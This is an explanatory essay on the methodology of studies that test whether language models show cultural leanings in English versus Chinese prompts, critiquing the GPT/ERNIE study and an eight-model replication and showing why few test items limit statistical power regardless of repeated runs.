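# Statistical power and generalisability in cultural claims about AI based on few test items and two models

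## How claims about the culture of AI models are tested

A language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its developer trains it first to predict the next fragment in a large body of human writing, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. GPT, from the American company OpenAI, and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, are language models. Because the people who wrote the training text had the habits and values of particular societies, some researchers suspect that a model's answers lean towards the outlook of a particular culture, and that this leaning depends on the language of the question.

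Researchers test claims about the culture of AI models with the tools of cultural psychology, which compares how people in different societies think and feel. They give a model a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and score its answers by the same rules.

### Items, runs and prompt languages

An item is one question, statement, vignette or puzzle. The researcher sends it to the model in a text prompt, with instructions on how to answer. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, published a typical template. The model receives a short scenario and four statements, which it must rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It must choose 4 if the scenario gives too little information, and justify its ratings in 20 to 50 words. Such instructions are part of the measurement, because the rule about choosing 4, for instance, could pull the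 ratings in both languages towards the middle and shrink any difference between them.

A run is one fresh answer by a model to an item, with no memory of earlier answers. Models usually pick each fragment of text partly by chance, so two runs of the same item can end in different ratings. A setting called temperature controls how random these picks are. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely fragment, and at higher values it picks others more often. A hundred runs are therefore closer to one person answering the same question a hundred times, forgetting each answer, than to a hundred people answering it once.

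The prompt language is the language in which a researcher gives the model a test item. Most of the studies discussed here use English and Chinese and measure the language effect, which is the mean score in Chinese minus the mean score in English. Researchers can calculate it for one item, one model or a whole study. Many also compare models by origin, meaning the country of the company that developed the model. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons. It tested one American and one Chinese system in both languages, with 100 runs of every task in each of the four conditions.

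### Social orientation and cognitive style

In psychology, a construct is the trait that a set of items is meant to measure. Two constructs dominate the work on English and Chinese.

Social orientation is how people see themselves in relation to others. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) distinguishes an independent view of the self from an interdependent one. People with an independent view explain their behaviour mainly by their own thoughts, feelings and abilities, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as part of a web of relationships and adjust to what the others in it seem to think and feel. In a meeting, for example, the first might voice an opinion that challenges the group, while the second might hold back to keep the peace (MIT Sloan, *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies*, 2025). One item that researchers have put to models is the statement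 "I respect decisions made by my group" (MIT Sloan, *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*). Stronger agreement counts as more interdependent.

Markus and Kitayama linked the independent view of the self with the United States and much of Western Europe, and the interdependent view with Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as Africa, Latin America and parts of southern Europe. They offered the contrast as a general tendency of whole cultures. They thought the typical American pattern might fit White middle-class men best.

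Cognitive style concerns how people take in and explain the world. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes analytic from holistic thinking. Analytic thinkers detach an object from its context, assign it to a category and use rules about the category to predict what the object will do. They rely on formal logic and avoid contradiction. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole field and explain events by the relationships within it. They accept some contradiction and look for a middle way. Nisbett and colleagues found Westerners more analytic and East Asians more holistic.

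Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, gave students ten sets of three words, like monkey, panda and banana, and asked which two in each set were most closely related. Pairing monkey with panda counts as categorical, the analytic choice, because both are animals, while pairing monkey with banana counts as relational, the holistic choice, because monkeys eat bananas. Each student's score was the number of relational pairs minus the number of categorical ones. Mainland Chinese students in Beijing averaged 3.24 when they took the test in Chinese and 1.63 when they took it in English, a language effect of about 1.6. Chinese students from Hong Kong and Singapore, who had learned English much earlier in life, showed no significant language effect.

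Results of this sort with bilingual people gave researchers a reason to expect something similar from models. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* traces the idea to a hypothesis in psycholinguistics that a language nudges bilinguals towards behaviour that suits the culture of its speakers. A model has processed a great deal of text in both languages, though it has no upbringing in either culture.

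Researchers often test interdependence and holistic thinking together because many psychologists think they are connected. *Culture and Attention* (Masuda, Batdorj and Senzaki, 2020) describes one explanation, which is that people who must keep track of others' feelings get into the habit of attending to context in general. It also warns against applying the East–West contrast to the rest of the world. In one study it reviews, Saudi and Lebanese participants were as interdependent and holistic as Japanese participants, but more assertive in their emotional experiences.

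### The figures that researchers report

In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives one model the statement "I respect decisions made by my group" 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English, and gets a rating from 1 to 7 each time. The Chinese ratings average 5.1 and the English ratings 4.5. The difference between these averages, 0.6 points, is the language effect for that item and that model.

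The ratings vary from run to run. The standard deviation measures this spread: it is, roughly, the distance of a typical rating from the average. Let it be 1.5 points in both languages. An average of 100 ratings is much steadier than a single rating, and the standard error measures how far the average itself would move about if the researcher repeated the whole exercise. For each language it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

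1.5 / √100 = 0.15

The standard error of the difference combines the two:

√(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

Because of the square root, the researcher needs four times as many runs to halve it.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.18 to 1.02. If the researcher repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The true difference here is only the one that would emerge from endless runs of the same item, in the same two wordings, on the same model.

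The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. In the example, the difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that language makes no difference. A low p-value also doesn't mean that the difference is large, because with enough runs even a true difference of a hundredth of a point will produce a low p-value.

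Researchers measure the size of a difference with Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. Here it is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. Psychologists commonly treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels come from research on people, where the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ. With a model, it may reflect only how much one system's answers to the same item vary. If a model almost always gives the same rating, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.1 points would give a "large" d of 1. So a d from repeated runs of a model is not comparable to a d between Americans and Chinese people.

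Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. If the true d is 0.4, 100 runs in each language will give a significant result about 80% of the time. With 25 runs in each, this drops to just over 25%. Hu and colleagues chose 100 runs per condition based on this reasoning. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a comparison of 100 runs with 100, that is a d of about 0.4.

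These calculations all treat variation between runs as the only source of chance. A different item, translation or model might have given another answer, and the standard error of 0.21 does not account for that. The calculations treat the item and the model as fixed factors, so the result applies only to that item and that model. Hu and colleagues use their tests only to describe differences between a model's outputs under set prompts and settings, and do not present them as estimates about any human population.

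### Four premises between the answers and the culture

What a researcher has at the end of such a study is a set of differences between answers, for certain items and certain models in two languages. The published conclusion is usually much wider. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, for example, tested GPT and ERNIE and concluded that generative AI models show cultural tendencies when people use them in different languages. To get from the differences to a conclusion of that width, one has to accept four premises:

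1. The difference in answers would recur with other items of the same kind.
2. The items represent the trait.
3. The models tested represent language models in general.
4. The difference is due to culture.

Any one of these four claims could be false while the other three were true, so each needs its own evidence. Sun and Wang object that the GPT and ERNIE study used 4 to 12 items per task and only two models, and that it did not rule out causes other than culture. These objections apply to several of the claims.

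Premise 1 is about the choice of items within one type of task. Ji and colleagues faced this problem in a study of people. In their first set of triads, 14 of the possible pairings counted as relational and only 11 as categorical, which favoured the holistic answer. For a second experiment they wrote new triads, each with exactly one pairing of either kind, and again found a language effect among mainland Chinese students and none among students in Hong Kong. Evidence for premise 1 also has to come from new items, because running the old items more times only makes the estimates for those items more precise.

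Even if the difference appeared on every possible triad, it might not extend to other tasks. A model could pair monkey with banana because the two words often occur together in its training text, and show no holistic leaning anywhere else. Premise 2 assumes this is not so, and psychologists take care over the equivalent step when they write questionnaires for people. Lux, Grover and Teo (2021), in *Development and Validation of the Holistic Cognition Scale*, started from definitions of four parts of holistic thought: attention, causality, contradiction and change. They drafted 55 items, had 41 management academics and doctoral students rate how well each one captured its definition, and kept 28 for further testing. The final scale has 16. Different measures of one trait can also correlate weakly. *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* reports a large study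 with ten measures of social orientation. The measures separated independent from interdependent groups, but the correlations among them were negligible, so a person's score on one was a poor guide to their score on another. Researchers would need to check whether models are more consistent.

Premise 3 extends the result from the models in the study to all other models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of three models, gives a reason for caution. It compared prompts in a user's native language with English prompts that named the same country, so that only the language changed. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, shifted further towards collectivist values in the native language, while Gemini, from Google, shifted the other way. A researcher who had tested only one of them and generalised the result would have got the direction wrong for the other.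 In an interview with Dolan for *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026), Lu and Zhang say they expect the pattern in their own study to appear more broadly, but advise readers to be cautious about other models and versions.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that a model belongs to a culture as a person does, so "due to culture" in premise 4 must mean something else. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the tendencies probably reflect cultural patterns in the training text. On that reading, the premise is that Chinese prompts draw out ways of thinking common among people who write in Chinese, and that nothing else about the two prompts explains the difference. Translation is the obvious alternative explanation. Ji and colleagues point out that the English word "pride" has two Chinese equivalents, one usually negative and the other only positive. A translator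 could choose either, and translating the Chinese back into English would not reveal a problem.

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* describes an audit of how seven models rated humans and AI in English and Chinese. Ratings of productivity and emotional perceptiveness differed between humans and AI only in English. These were the two qualities whose meaning had shifted in the Chinese translation. The Chinese word for "productive", for example, stressed efficiency rather than output. But the models' ratings of intrinsic worth also differed somewhat between the languages, even though the Chinese wording for that quality had passed the check. Bad translation therefore can't explain all the differences. Even if it were ruled out, there could be causes other than culture, such as the topics common in each language's training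 text or the way a model splits text in each language into tokens.

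## The GPT and ERNIE study and the eight-model study that disputes it

Lu and colleagues published their study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They expected a model's answers to be more interdependent and more holistic in Chinese than in English. They tested this on GPT (gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI released in November 2023) and then repeated the tests on ERNIE (ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205). Dolan reports that each model completed each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, and that the researchers reset it between runs.

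### Seven tasks in two languages

Four of the seven tasks measured social orientation. Three were questionnaires on collectivism, with statements such as "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties" (MIT Sloan gives this example). The fourth, the Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale, consists of pairs of circles that range from separate to almost completely overlapping. The model picked the pair that best showed how close a person is to family, friends, relatives or colleagues. In Chinese, both models gave more collectivist ratings and picked circles with more overlap.

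The other three tasks measured cognitive style. In the attribution task, the models read short stories about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality and circumstances explained it. They gave more weight to circumstances in Chinese and to personality in English. The second task used syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. One argued that all things made of plants are healthy and cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. The logic is valid, although the conclusion is absurd. The models were more likely to reject such arguments in Chinese than in English. In the third task, the models estimated the probability of a future change, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults. They gave higher probabilities in Chinese, which fits the holistic view that things keep changing.

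Lu and colleagues also analysed the wording of the answers. In Chinese, the models more often replied that the answer depended on the situation, or gave a range of scores instead of one number. The researchers took both as signs of holistic thinking. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, which were set for differences between people.

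In a further test without questionnaires, the researchers asked GPT to choose between advertising slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. One insurance slogan included the phrase "your peace of mind", and the other included "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. This is useful evidence because choosing a slogan is quite unlike rating a statement about groups, but it could have a narrower explanation. If Chinese insurance advertisements tend to mention families, a model could learn that pattern without showing a collectivist leaning elsewhere.

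Finally, Lu and colleagues asked the questions in English but added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China." The English answers then became more interdependent and holistic, and close to the usual Chinese ones. These analyses, which the researchers described as exploratory, matter to the dispute because Sun and Wang used a similar instruction in one of their experiments.

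### Items, temperature and materials

Sun and Wang report that the original study used 21 items across its three questionnaires, plus 12 for attribution, 4 for the syllogisms and 4 for the expectation of change. They also state that Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 0. If so, the 100 runs of each item would produce nearly the same answer every time and could not be treated as 100 independent observations.

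The unit of analysis seems to have been the run. Dolan gives the sample size as 200 responses per task, 100 in each language. Hu and colleagues say they chose 100 runs per condition using a power analysis that followed the one in the original study. Such an analysis is based on the number of runs and does not account for the number of items.

Lu and colleagues' paper probably gave examples of its test items but not the full set. Sun and Wang complain that Lu and colleagues released no prompts or test items, "even in sample form", but that can't be quite right, because Sun and Wang also write that they modelled their own items on examples in the paper and reused its picture of the circles. Still, without the exact wording in both languages, nobody can repeat the tests or check the translations.

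MIT Sloan's press release said that "Generative AI is not culturally neutral" and that the tendencies were robust across measures and prompt formats in both models. Lu and Zhang were more careful about other models and versions when they spoke to Dolan, and according to the interview, the pattern might not hold in languages such as Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. This more cautious account fits a study of two models much better, and most of the criticism that followed would not refute it.

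### The objections

Sun and Wang published their critique in October 2025. They accept that the original findings are "statistically robust" and mainly dispute what the findings mean and how far they extend.

Lu and Zhang present their work as a challenge to the common assumption that models are culturally neutral. Sun and Wang dispute its novelty, arguing that specialists never assumed this because they have long known that training text and the way a model splits up words affect its output in different languages. They may well be right, but the result's novelty has no bearing on whether it is true.

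They also object to anthropomorphism, or describing a machine as if it were a person. They argue that a collectivism scale presupposes a respondent with a sense of self, which a model lacks. But Lu and Zhang also deny that AI has a culture in the way humans do, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether terms like "social orientation" are a harmless shorthand for a pattern in the answers.

Sun and Wang then argue that the "born and living in China" prompt counts against the original study, because a tendency that one sentence can alter isn't intrinsic to the model. I think this argument misses the study's claim.

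 Lu and colleagues describe what the models do by default, and a default that users can override is still a default.

The objection about memorised material is harder to answer. Most of the scales are public, so they were probably in the models' training data, perhaps along with reports of how Chinese and American people respond to them. A model could then repeat a textbook finding. Sun and Wang say that Lu and colleagues mentioned steps against this but gave no details, and that only the attribution task used unpublished items. That task is therefore the most informative on this point, and its result also went in the predicted direction.

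Sun and Wang object that the original study tests only two constructs and uses few items and models. They add that the data show at most how GPT and ERNIE differ, not how American and Chinese models differ. This last point is only partly fair, because the original study mainly compared two languages within the same model and used ERNIE to repeat the GPT result.

### Eight models and four experiments

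Sun and Wang then ran their own tests on eight newer models, four from American companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four from Chinese companies (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). They tested each model in both languages at temperature 0. They tried one prompt template that set the scene of a psychology experiment and one that did not, found no significant difference, and report the results from the first.

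They lacked the original items, so they wrote new ones based on the scales that Lu and colleagues had cited. They call this a conceptual replication, which means testing the same idea with different materials.

Experiment 1 replaced the three collectivism questionnaires with 60 items that asked the model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a situation such as a conflict between two people would improve. Adding a reminder that people often grow and change raised the ratings by 0.165 on average, a very large effect (d = 2.1). The language effect averaged only 0.005 and was not significant (p = 0.15).

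Experiment 2 replaced the attribution task with one that used 30 stories, each with four statements to rate from 1 to 7. The average language effect was 0.023 points and again not significant. But Qwen's ratings were more than half a point higher in Chinese, while those of GPT and ERNIE were slightly lower.

Experiment 4 replaced the questions about the expectation of change with 30 short scenarios about two people. For each scenario, the model rated how likely a statement about the pair's future relationship was. The average effect of language was −0.004 points (p = 0.917), but GPT's ratings were significantly higher in Chinese and Kimi's were significantly lower.

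The table gives the language effects Sun and Wang report for each model in these three experiments. A positive number means higher ratings in Chinese, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Experiment 1: change (0 to 1) | Experiment 2: attribution (1 to 7) | Experiment 4: relationships (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.008 | −0.183* | 0.23* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.010 | 0.033 | 0.23 |
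| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.005 | −0.025 | −0.10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.13 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.30* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.025* | −0.008 | −0.10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.008 | −0.175* | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.015* | 0.567* | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.005 | 0.023 | −0.004 |

Seven of the 24 results for individual models are significant, though chance alone would produce only one or two. Four of the seven are positive and three are negative, so the averages are near zero even though language affected some of the models.

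Experiment 3 asked for yes-or-no answers to 30 syllogism items. Sun and Wang found no effect of prompt language (p = 0.914 in a regression that allowed for differences between models). They report that Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave the same answer in both languages on 86.7% to 93.3% of items. That leaves two to four disagreements per model, too few for an exact test to reach significance even if all went the same way.

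Sun and Wang also gave the models a four-item picture task using the circles from the original study. Only ERNIE answered differently in the two languages, which they describe as consistent with the original result. They ran no statistical test on so few items.

The researchers who tested eight models conclude that the tendencies found in the original GPT and ERNIE study were fragile and depended on the particular models and tasks, and that prompt language alone does not reliably change a model's cultural orientation.

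Their paper has some inconsistencies. In Experiment 1, the main table reports no effect of model origin (p = 0.15), but the detailed results show significantly higher ratings from the Chinese companies' models (p = 0.0089). Those models also gave significantly higher ratings in Chinese than in English when Sun and Wang pooled them (p = 0.021), although the difference was only 0.01. The results table for Experiment 4 lists DeepSeek as an American model. None of this changes the small overall averages, but it makes the comparisons by origin unreliable.

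### Whether the second study tests the same claim

A tendency common to all language models should still appear with new items and new model versions, so Sun and Wang's approach is a fair test of the broadest reading of the original study. But they changed much more than the number of items and models, and several of the changes could remove a language effect that was there before.

The largest change is in Experiment 1, where scenarios about whether people and situations change replaced questionnaires about loyalty to a group. The original study treated beliefs about change as part of cognitive style. A model could agree more strongly in Chinese that individuals should stick with their group, and still give the same odds in both languages that two people will settle a quarrel. Sun and Wang say that they embedded the collectivism scales in richer scenarios, but their published example has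 nothing about putting a group first. The reminder that people grow and change is also a problem, because it puts into the prompts in both languages the belief that the Chinese prompt was supposed to draw out. Without the questionnaires, the four-item picture task is the only clear test of social orientation left.

Sun and Wang write in their methods summary that they instructed the models in Experiment 2 to respond as an "average Chinese person". They appear to have done this in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so using it in both languages would probably shrink the difference between the English and Chinese answers.

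*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* allows for this problem in its design. Some of its prompts ended with a sentence such as "I am from India". If a model then scored the same in both languages, the paper would attribute the result to the stated country, not the language. The comparison with Experiment 2 is imperfect because the sentence described the user, whereas Experiment 2 told the models to answer as a Chinese person. But equal ratings in Experiment 2 could likewise mean that the models followed that instruction, so they would not show that language makes no difference without it.

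The scoring of Experiment 2 raises another doubt. A holistic respondent should rate statements about circumstances higher and statements about personality lower. If a researcher averages both kinds without reversing the scores for one of them, the two shifts offset each other. Hu and colleagues scored the two kinds of cause separately in their attribution task. Chinese prompts raised the ratings of collective causes by 0.12 points and lowered those of individual causes by 0.06. The plain average of the two changes would be only 0.03.

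Sun and Wang don't explain how they combined the four ratings for each story. Their p-values fit a test on 120 pairs of ratings per model (30 stories times four statements), so they apparently analysed each rating separately. If they did not reverse any scores, readers can learn very little about attribution from the average of 0.023, and the negative figures for GPT and ERNIE would not mean that these models became less holistic in Chinese.

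The rule to choose 4 when a scenario gives too little information came with an instruction not to assume unstated details, including "cultural background". A short story about someone who arrives late rarely gives enough evidence to decide between personality and circumstances. A cultural leaning would show in which explanation the model assumes, and the rule discourages it from assuming either. Suppose that a model would normally average 5 in Chinese and 4 in English. If the rule made it answer 4 on 70% of the statements in both languages, and the rest kept their usual averages, the difference would drop from 1 point to 0.3.

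This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect sizes in Experiment 2 imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so the models did not answer 4 every time. The rule would also have suppressed replies that Lu and colleagues had counted as a finding. Their models could say that the answer depended on the situation or give a range, whereas Sun and Wang required a single score.

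Sun and Wang asked for written reasons to encourage "more deliberate reasoning". This could reduce habitual differences between answers in different languages, especially because the instructions told the models to weigh personal against environmental factors, which directs attention to both kinds of cause in any language. But the effect is limited because the published template puts the score before the reasoning. Models produce text in order, so the written reasons can't influence the score, though some models work through a problem before they start the visible answer.

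The syllogisms changed too. The original study used ones that set valid logic against common knowledge, as with the healthy cigarettes, while Sun and Wang set logic against collectivist values to test whether Chinese prompts made models accept invalid conclusions that favoured the group. A model might trust common knowledge over logic without favouring groups. It's also unclear what the models had to judge. One description of the experiment refers to "intuitive acceptability" and another to whether the conclusion follows logically, but the original task was designed to separate the two.

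The detailed results for Experiment 3 compare accuracy on knowledge questions and reasoning questions, a distinction missing from the description of the syllogisms. Accuracy for individual models ranges from about 32% to 47%, below the roughly 50% that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. These were capable models, so either "correct" meant something other than ordinary logical validity or something went wrong in the scoring. This experiment is weak evidence either way.

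Finally, the two studies have no model in common. Sun and Wang describe GPT and ERNIE as controls, but GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 are different systems from the versions in the original study. Developers might have trained the newer models on a different mix of languages, or tuned them more strongly towards one standard style of answer. The original result could then hold for the older models but not the newer ones. Researchers would need to give both sets of items to both generations of models to separate the effect of new models from that of new items.

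Experiment 4 comes closest to the original study. It kept the topic of change, used more items and did not ask the models to take the role of a Chinese person, as far as Sun and Wang's description shows. It still asked them to give reasons and to base their answers only on the details in the scenario. GPT's effect went in the direction that Lu and colleagues had found, ERNIE's was positive but not significant, and the average over all eight models was practically zero. This is the critics' best evidence that the pattern does not extend to newer models in general, but it is not evidence that the original finding about GPT was wrong.

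### The journal's answer and the follow-up studies

Sun and Wang sent their concerns to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which declined to publish them. According to the journal's explanation, which they quote in a footnote, the critique added no further clarity about the original findings and did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize" them strongly enough. The journal was judging whether the critique merited publication as a reply, and it does not dispute the eight-model data in the quoted passage. Sun and Wang respond that the original study breaks principles the same journal had published, in a comment, for testing the cognitive abilities of models.

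The journal's position has some support, because a test of different models on different tasks can't easily overturn a finding about two particular versions. But the original paper's title and abstract refer to generative AI models in general, and the critique is relevant to that wider claim.

Lu, Song and Zhang do not appear to have published a reply. Dolan's interview with Lu and Zhang came out in January 2026, three months after the critique, and doesn't mention it. The MIT Sloan faculty page for Lu, the lead author, quotes a more recent comment he made to the magazine *Slate*: "I doubt that we could remove every cultural tendency from a model". He said language and culture are too closely intertwined.

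No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest follow-up, published by Hu and colleagues in January 2026, used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. In its attribution task, language had small effects in the same direction that Lu and colleagues had found (d = 0.34 for collective causes and 0.23 for individual ones). The effect on individual causes came from ERNIE, because GPT-4o showed no significant change.

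On word triads like those of Ji and colleagues, the models' average scores were almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04). But ERNIE scored about 1.5 points lower in Chinese, the opposite of the human pattern. For the overall averages to be so close, GPT-4o must have scored about 1.6 points higher in Chinese. When describing pictures, the models mentioned more objects in English, which is also the opposite of what the cultural account predicts. So newer versions of the same two model families did show language effects, but the direction depended on the task and the model.

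Other work from 2026 is just as mixed. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret words such as "this" and "that". In one condition, 81.5% of English speakers but only 52.0% of Chinese speakers chose the same answer. The models, by contrast, answered in much the same way in both languages.

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, by contrast, reports a clear effect in GPT-4o. The model read a message from a friend and rated, among other things, how likely it was to recommend a therapist. The average rating was 81.20 when the message was in English and 72.27 in Chinese. GPT-4o also rated the friend as more depressed in English, by about 1.5 points, and DeepSeek-V3 showed a difference in the same direction. But describing the people in the story as living in China rather than the United States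 raised GPT-4o's depression rating by 2.3 points. The Chinese language and the Chinese setting moved the same rating in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if both evoke the same cultural outlook.

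## Repeated answers, test items and statistical power

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether bilingual people sound more collectivist in Chinese than in English. She recruits one person, Mei, and has her answer the same four questions 100 times in each language, using a drug that erases Mei's memory of each round. The 800 answers show precisely how Mei answers those four questions, but not how anyone else would. After the first few rounds, they also add almost nothing to what the psychologist knows about how Mei would answer a fifth question.

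A study that gives one model four items, with 100 runs in each language, has the same design. The people who weren't asked correspond to other models, which matter for premise 3. The lack of a fifth question is the problem for premise 1, the claim that the difference in answers would recur with other items of the same kind.

### Fixed and random factors

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. The usual test shows whether other people would probably read these nouns faster than these verbs. It doesn't show whether people would read other nouns faster than other verbs, which is what the experimenter wants to claim. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

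Test items are a fixed factor if the conclusion is only about those items, and a random factor if they serve as a sample from a larger population that the conclusion is about. A bank whose chatbot puts one question to a model a million times a day may care only about that question and can treat it as fixed. A researcher who writes that a model is more collectivist in Chinese is generalising to questions the model has not been asked, and so has to treat the items as random.

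According to Judd, Westfall and Kenny's *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), psychologists learn early to treat participants as a random factor, but then average over the words, faces or therapists in a study as if these could not have been different. This mistake produces too many false positives, meaning significant results where there is no real effect. Their earlier paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), showed substantial biases of this kind using well-known data sets from their field. In extreme cases, simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* produced a false-positive rate at least ten times the intended one.

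One objection is that researchers can't draw a random sample of collectivism items, because no list of all possible items exists. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, similarly criticises papers that call for dozens or hundreds of stimuli but say little about how to choose them. It argues that researchers should choose stimuli so that any effect they have comes from the hypothesised cause. That is good advice, and 20 carefully chosen items are probably more useful than 200 careless ones. But the language effect may still differ between items however researchers choose them, and with only four items it's hard to tell by how much.

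### What more runs can and cannot do

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much each kind of repetition helps. Miller wrote it for people who test model capabilities, but the same mathematics applies to questionnaires.

Each item has a true average, the one that endless runs would produce. These averages differ from item to item, and their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the variance between items. A single run also misses its item's true average by some random amount, and the variance of these misses is the run variance. If a researcher averages K runs of an item, the misses partly cancel and their variance shrinks to the run variance divided by K. Averaging over n independent items then divides everything by n:

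variance of the mean score = (variance between items + run variance / K) / n

K appears only in the run variance term, so more runs can shrink that term toward zero but don't change the variance between items. However large K is, the variance of the mean score can't fall below the variance between items divided by n, and only adding items can lower that limit.

Miller gives an example in which a model gets each question right or wrong, and its chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between runs of the same question is then twice the variance between questions. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

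To measure a language effect, the researcher can put every item in both languages and take the difference for each one. This removes a good deal of noise, because an item that attracts high ratings in any language does so on both sides of the subtraction. What remains between items is the variance of their language effects. The run variance now counts twice, once for each language:

variance of the language effect = (variance of item effects + 2 × run variance / K) / n

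Judd and colleagues found the same limit in experiments on people. If the number of stimuli stays small, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a ceiling. They plotted power for a medium effect with 8 or 32 stimuli and up to 4,096 participants, and the curves levelled off well below 100% when the stimuli were few or highly variable. They note that this surprises many researchers. In one meta-analysis they cite, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

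### The same data tested in two ways

Suppose a researcher gives a model four items, each rated from 1 to 7, with 100 runs per language. The language effects of the four items are −0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. The ratings of any one item have a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs.

Many researchers would treat each run of the four items as if it were one participant who had filled in the questionnaire. The score for a run is the average of four ratings, so its standard deviation is 0.5 / √4 = 0.25. Cohen's d is then 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, which is enormous by the standards of psychology. The standard error of the difference between 100 runs and 100 runs is

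√(0.25²/100 + 0.25²/100) ≈ 0.035

The t-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is about 14, and the p-value is close to zero.

The alternative is to treat the items as the sample. This gives four observations, one language effect per item, so the standard error is 0.6 / √4 = 0.3 and t is only about 1.7. Because so few observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, t has to be larger to be significant. With 3 degrees of freedom (the number of items minus one), it has to exceed 3.18, compared with 1.96 in a very large sample. The p-value is about 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 1.45 points.

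The arithmetic is correct in both cases. With 800 answers, the first test is strong evidence that the model gives higher ratings in Chinese on average over these four items, but it gives no reason to expect the same from four new items. The standard error for one item is about 0.07, so even the item with an effect of −0.2 is significant by itself, in the opposite direction to the average.

The run-based test would also give a significant result in about 80% of four-item studies if language effects averaged zero over all possible items, with the same spread of 0.6. The average of any four items would typically be 0.2 or 0.3 points above or below zero by chance, and a difference of only 0.07 points is enough for significance in this test.

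A simpler test leads to the same conclusion as the item-based one. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes software that flips the signs of the item differences in every possible combination and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. This works because, if language made no systematic difference, each item's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Four items allow only 16 combinations, and in this example four of them are at least as extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Even if all four items had gone the same way, p would be 2/16, or 0.125. A study therefore needs at least six items to reach significance at the 0.05 level on this test, whatever the model answers.

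All of this depends heavily on the standard deviation of 0.6. If the four effects had varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the item-based t would be 10 and the p-value about 0.002, and the four items would be good evidence about similar items. Readers therefore need to see how much the items differed, because a small number of items doesn't by itself refute a study. The researchers who tested GPT and ERNIE could answer much of this criticism by publishing the average for each item in each language.

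The next table gives the standard error of the mean language effect for different ways of spending runs, with the spreads from the example.

| Items | Runs per item in each language | Answers in each language | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.05 |

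Going from 10 runs to 10,000 hardly improves precision. With 400 answers in each language, an estimate based on 40 items is three times as precise as one based on four. Experiments on people often use few items for a good reason, which is that participants get tired or bored, but that reason doesn't apply to models. Writing good items takes work, but a model can answer 400 different questions as easily as four questions 100 times each.

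A power analysis based on runs can therefore mislead. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* makes this point about psychology, where conventional power calculations assume that stimuli contribute no random variation. The 100 runs per language in Lu and colleagues' study, and in Hu and colleagues' follow-up, give good power to detect a difference for the items used, but they do not establish the power to detect a difference that would hold for other items.

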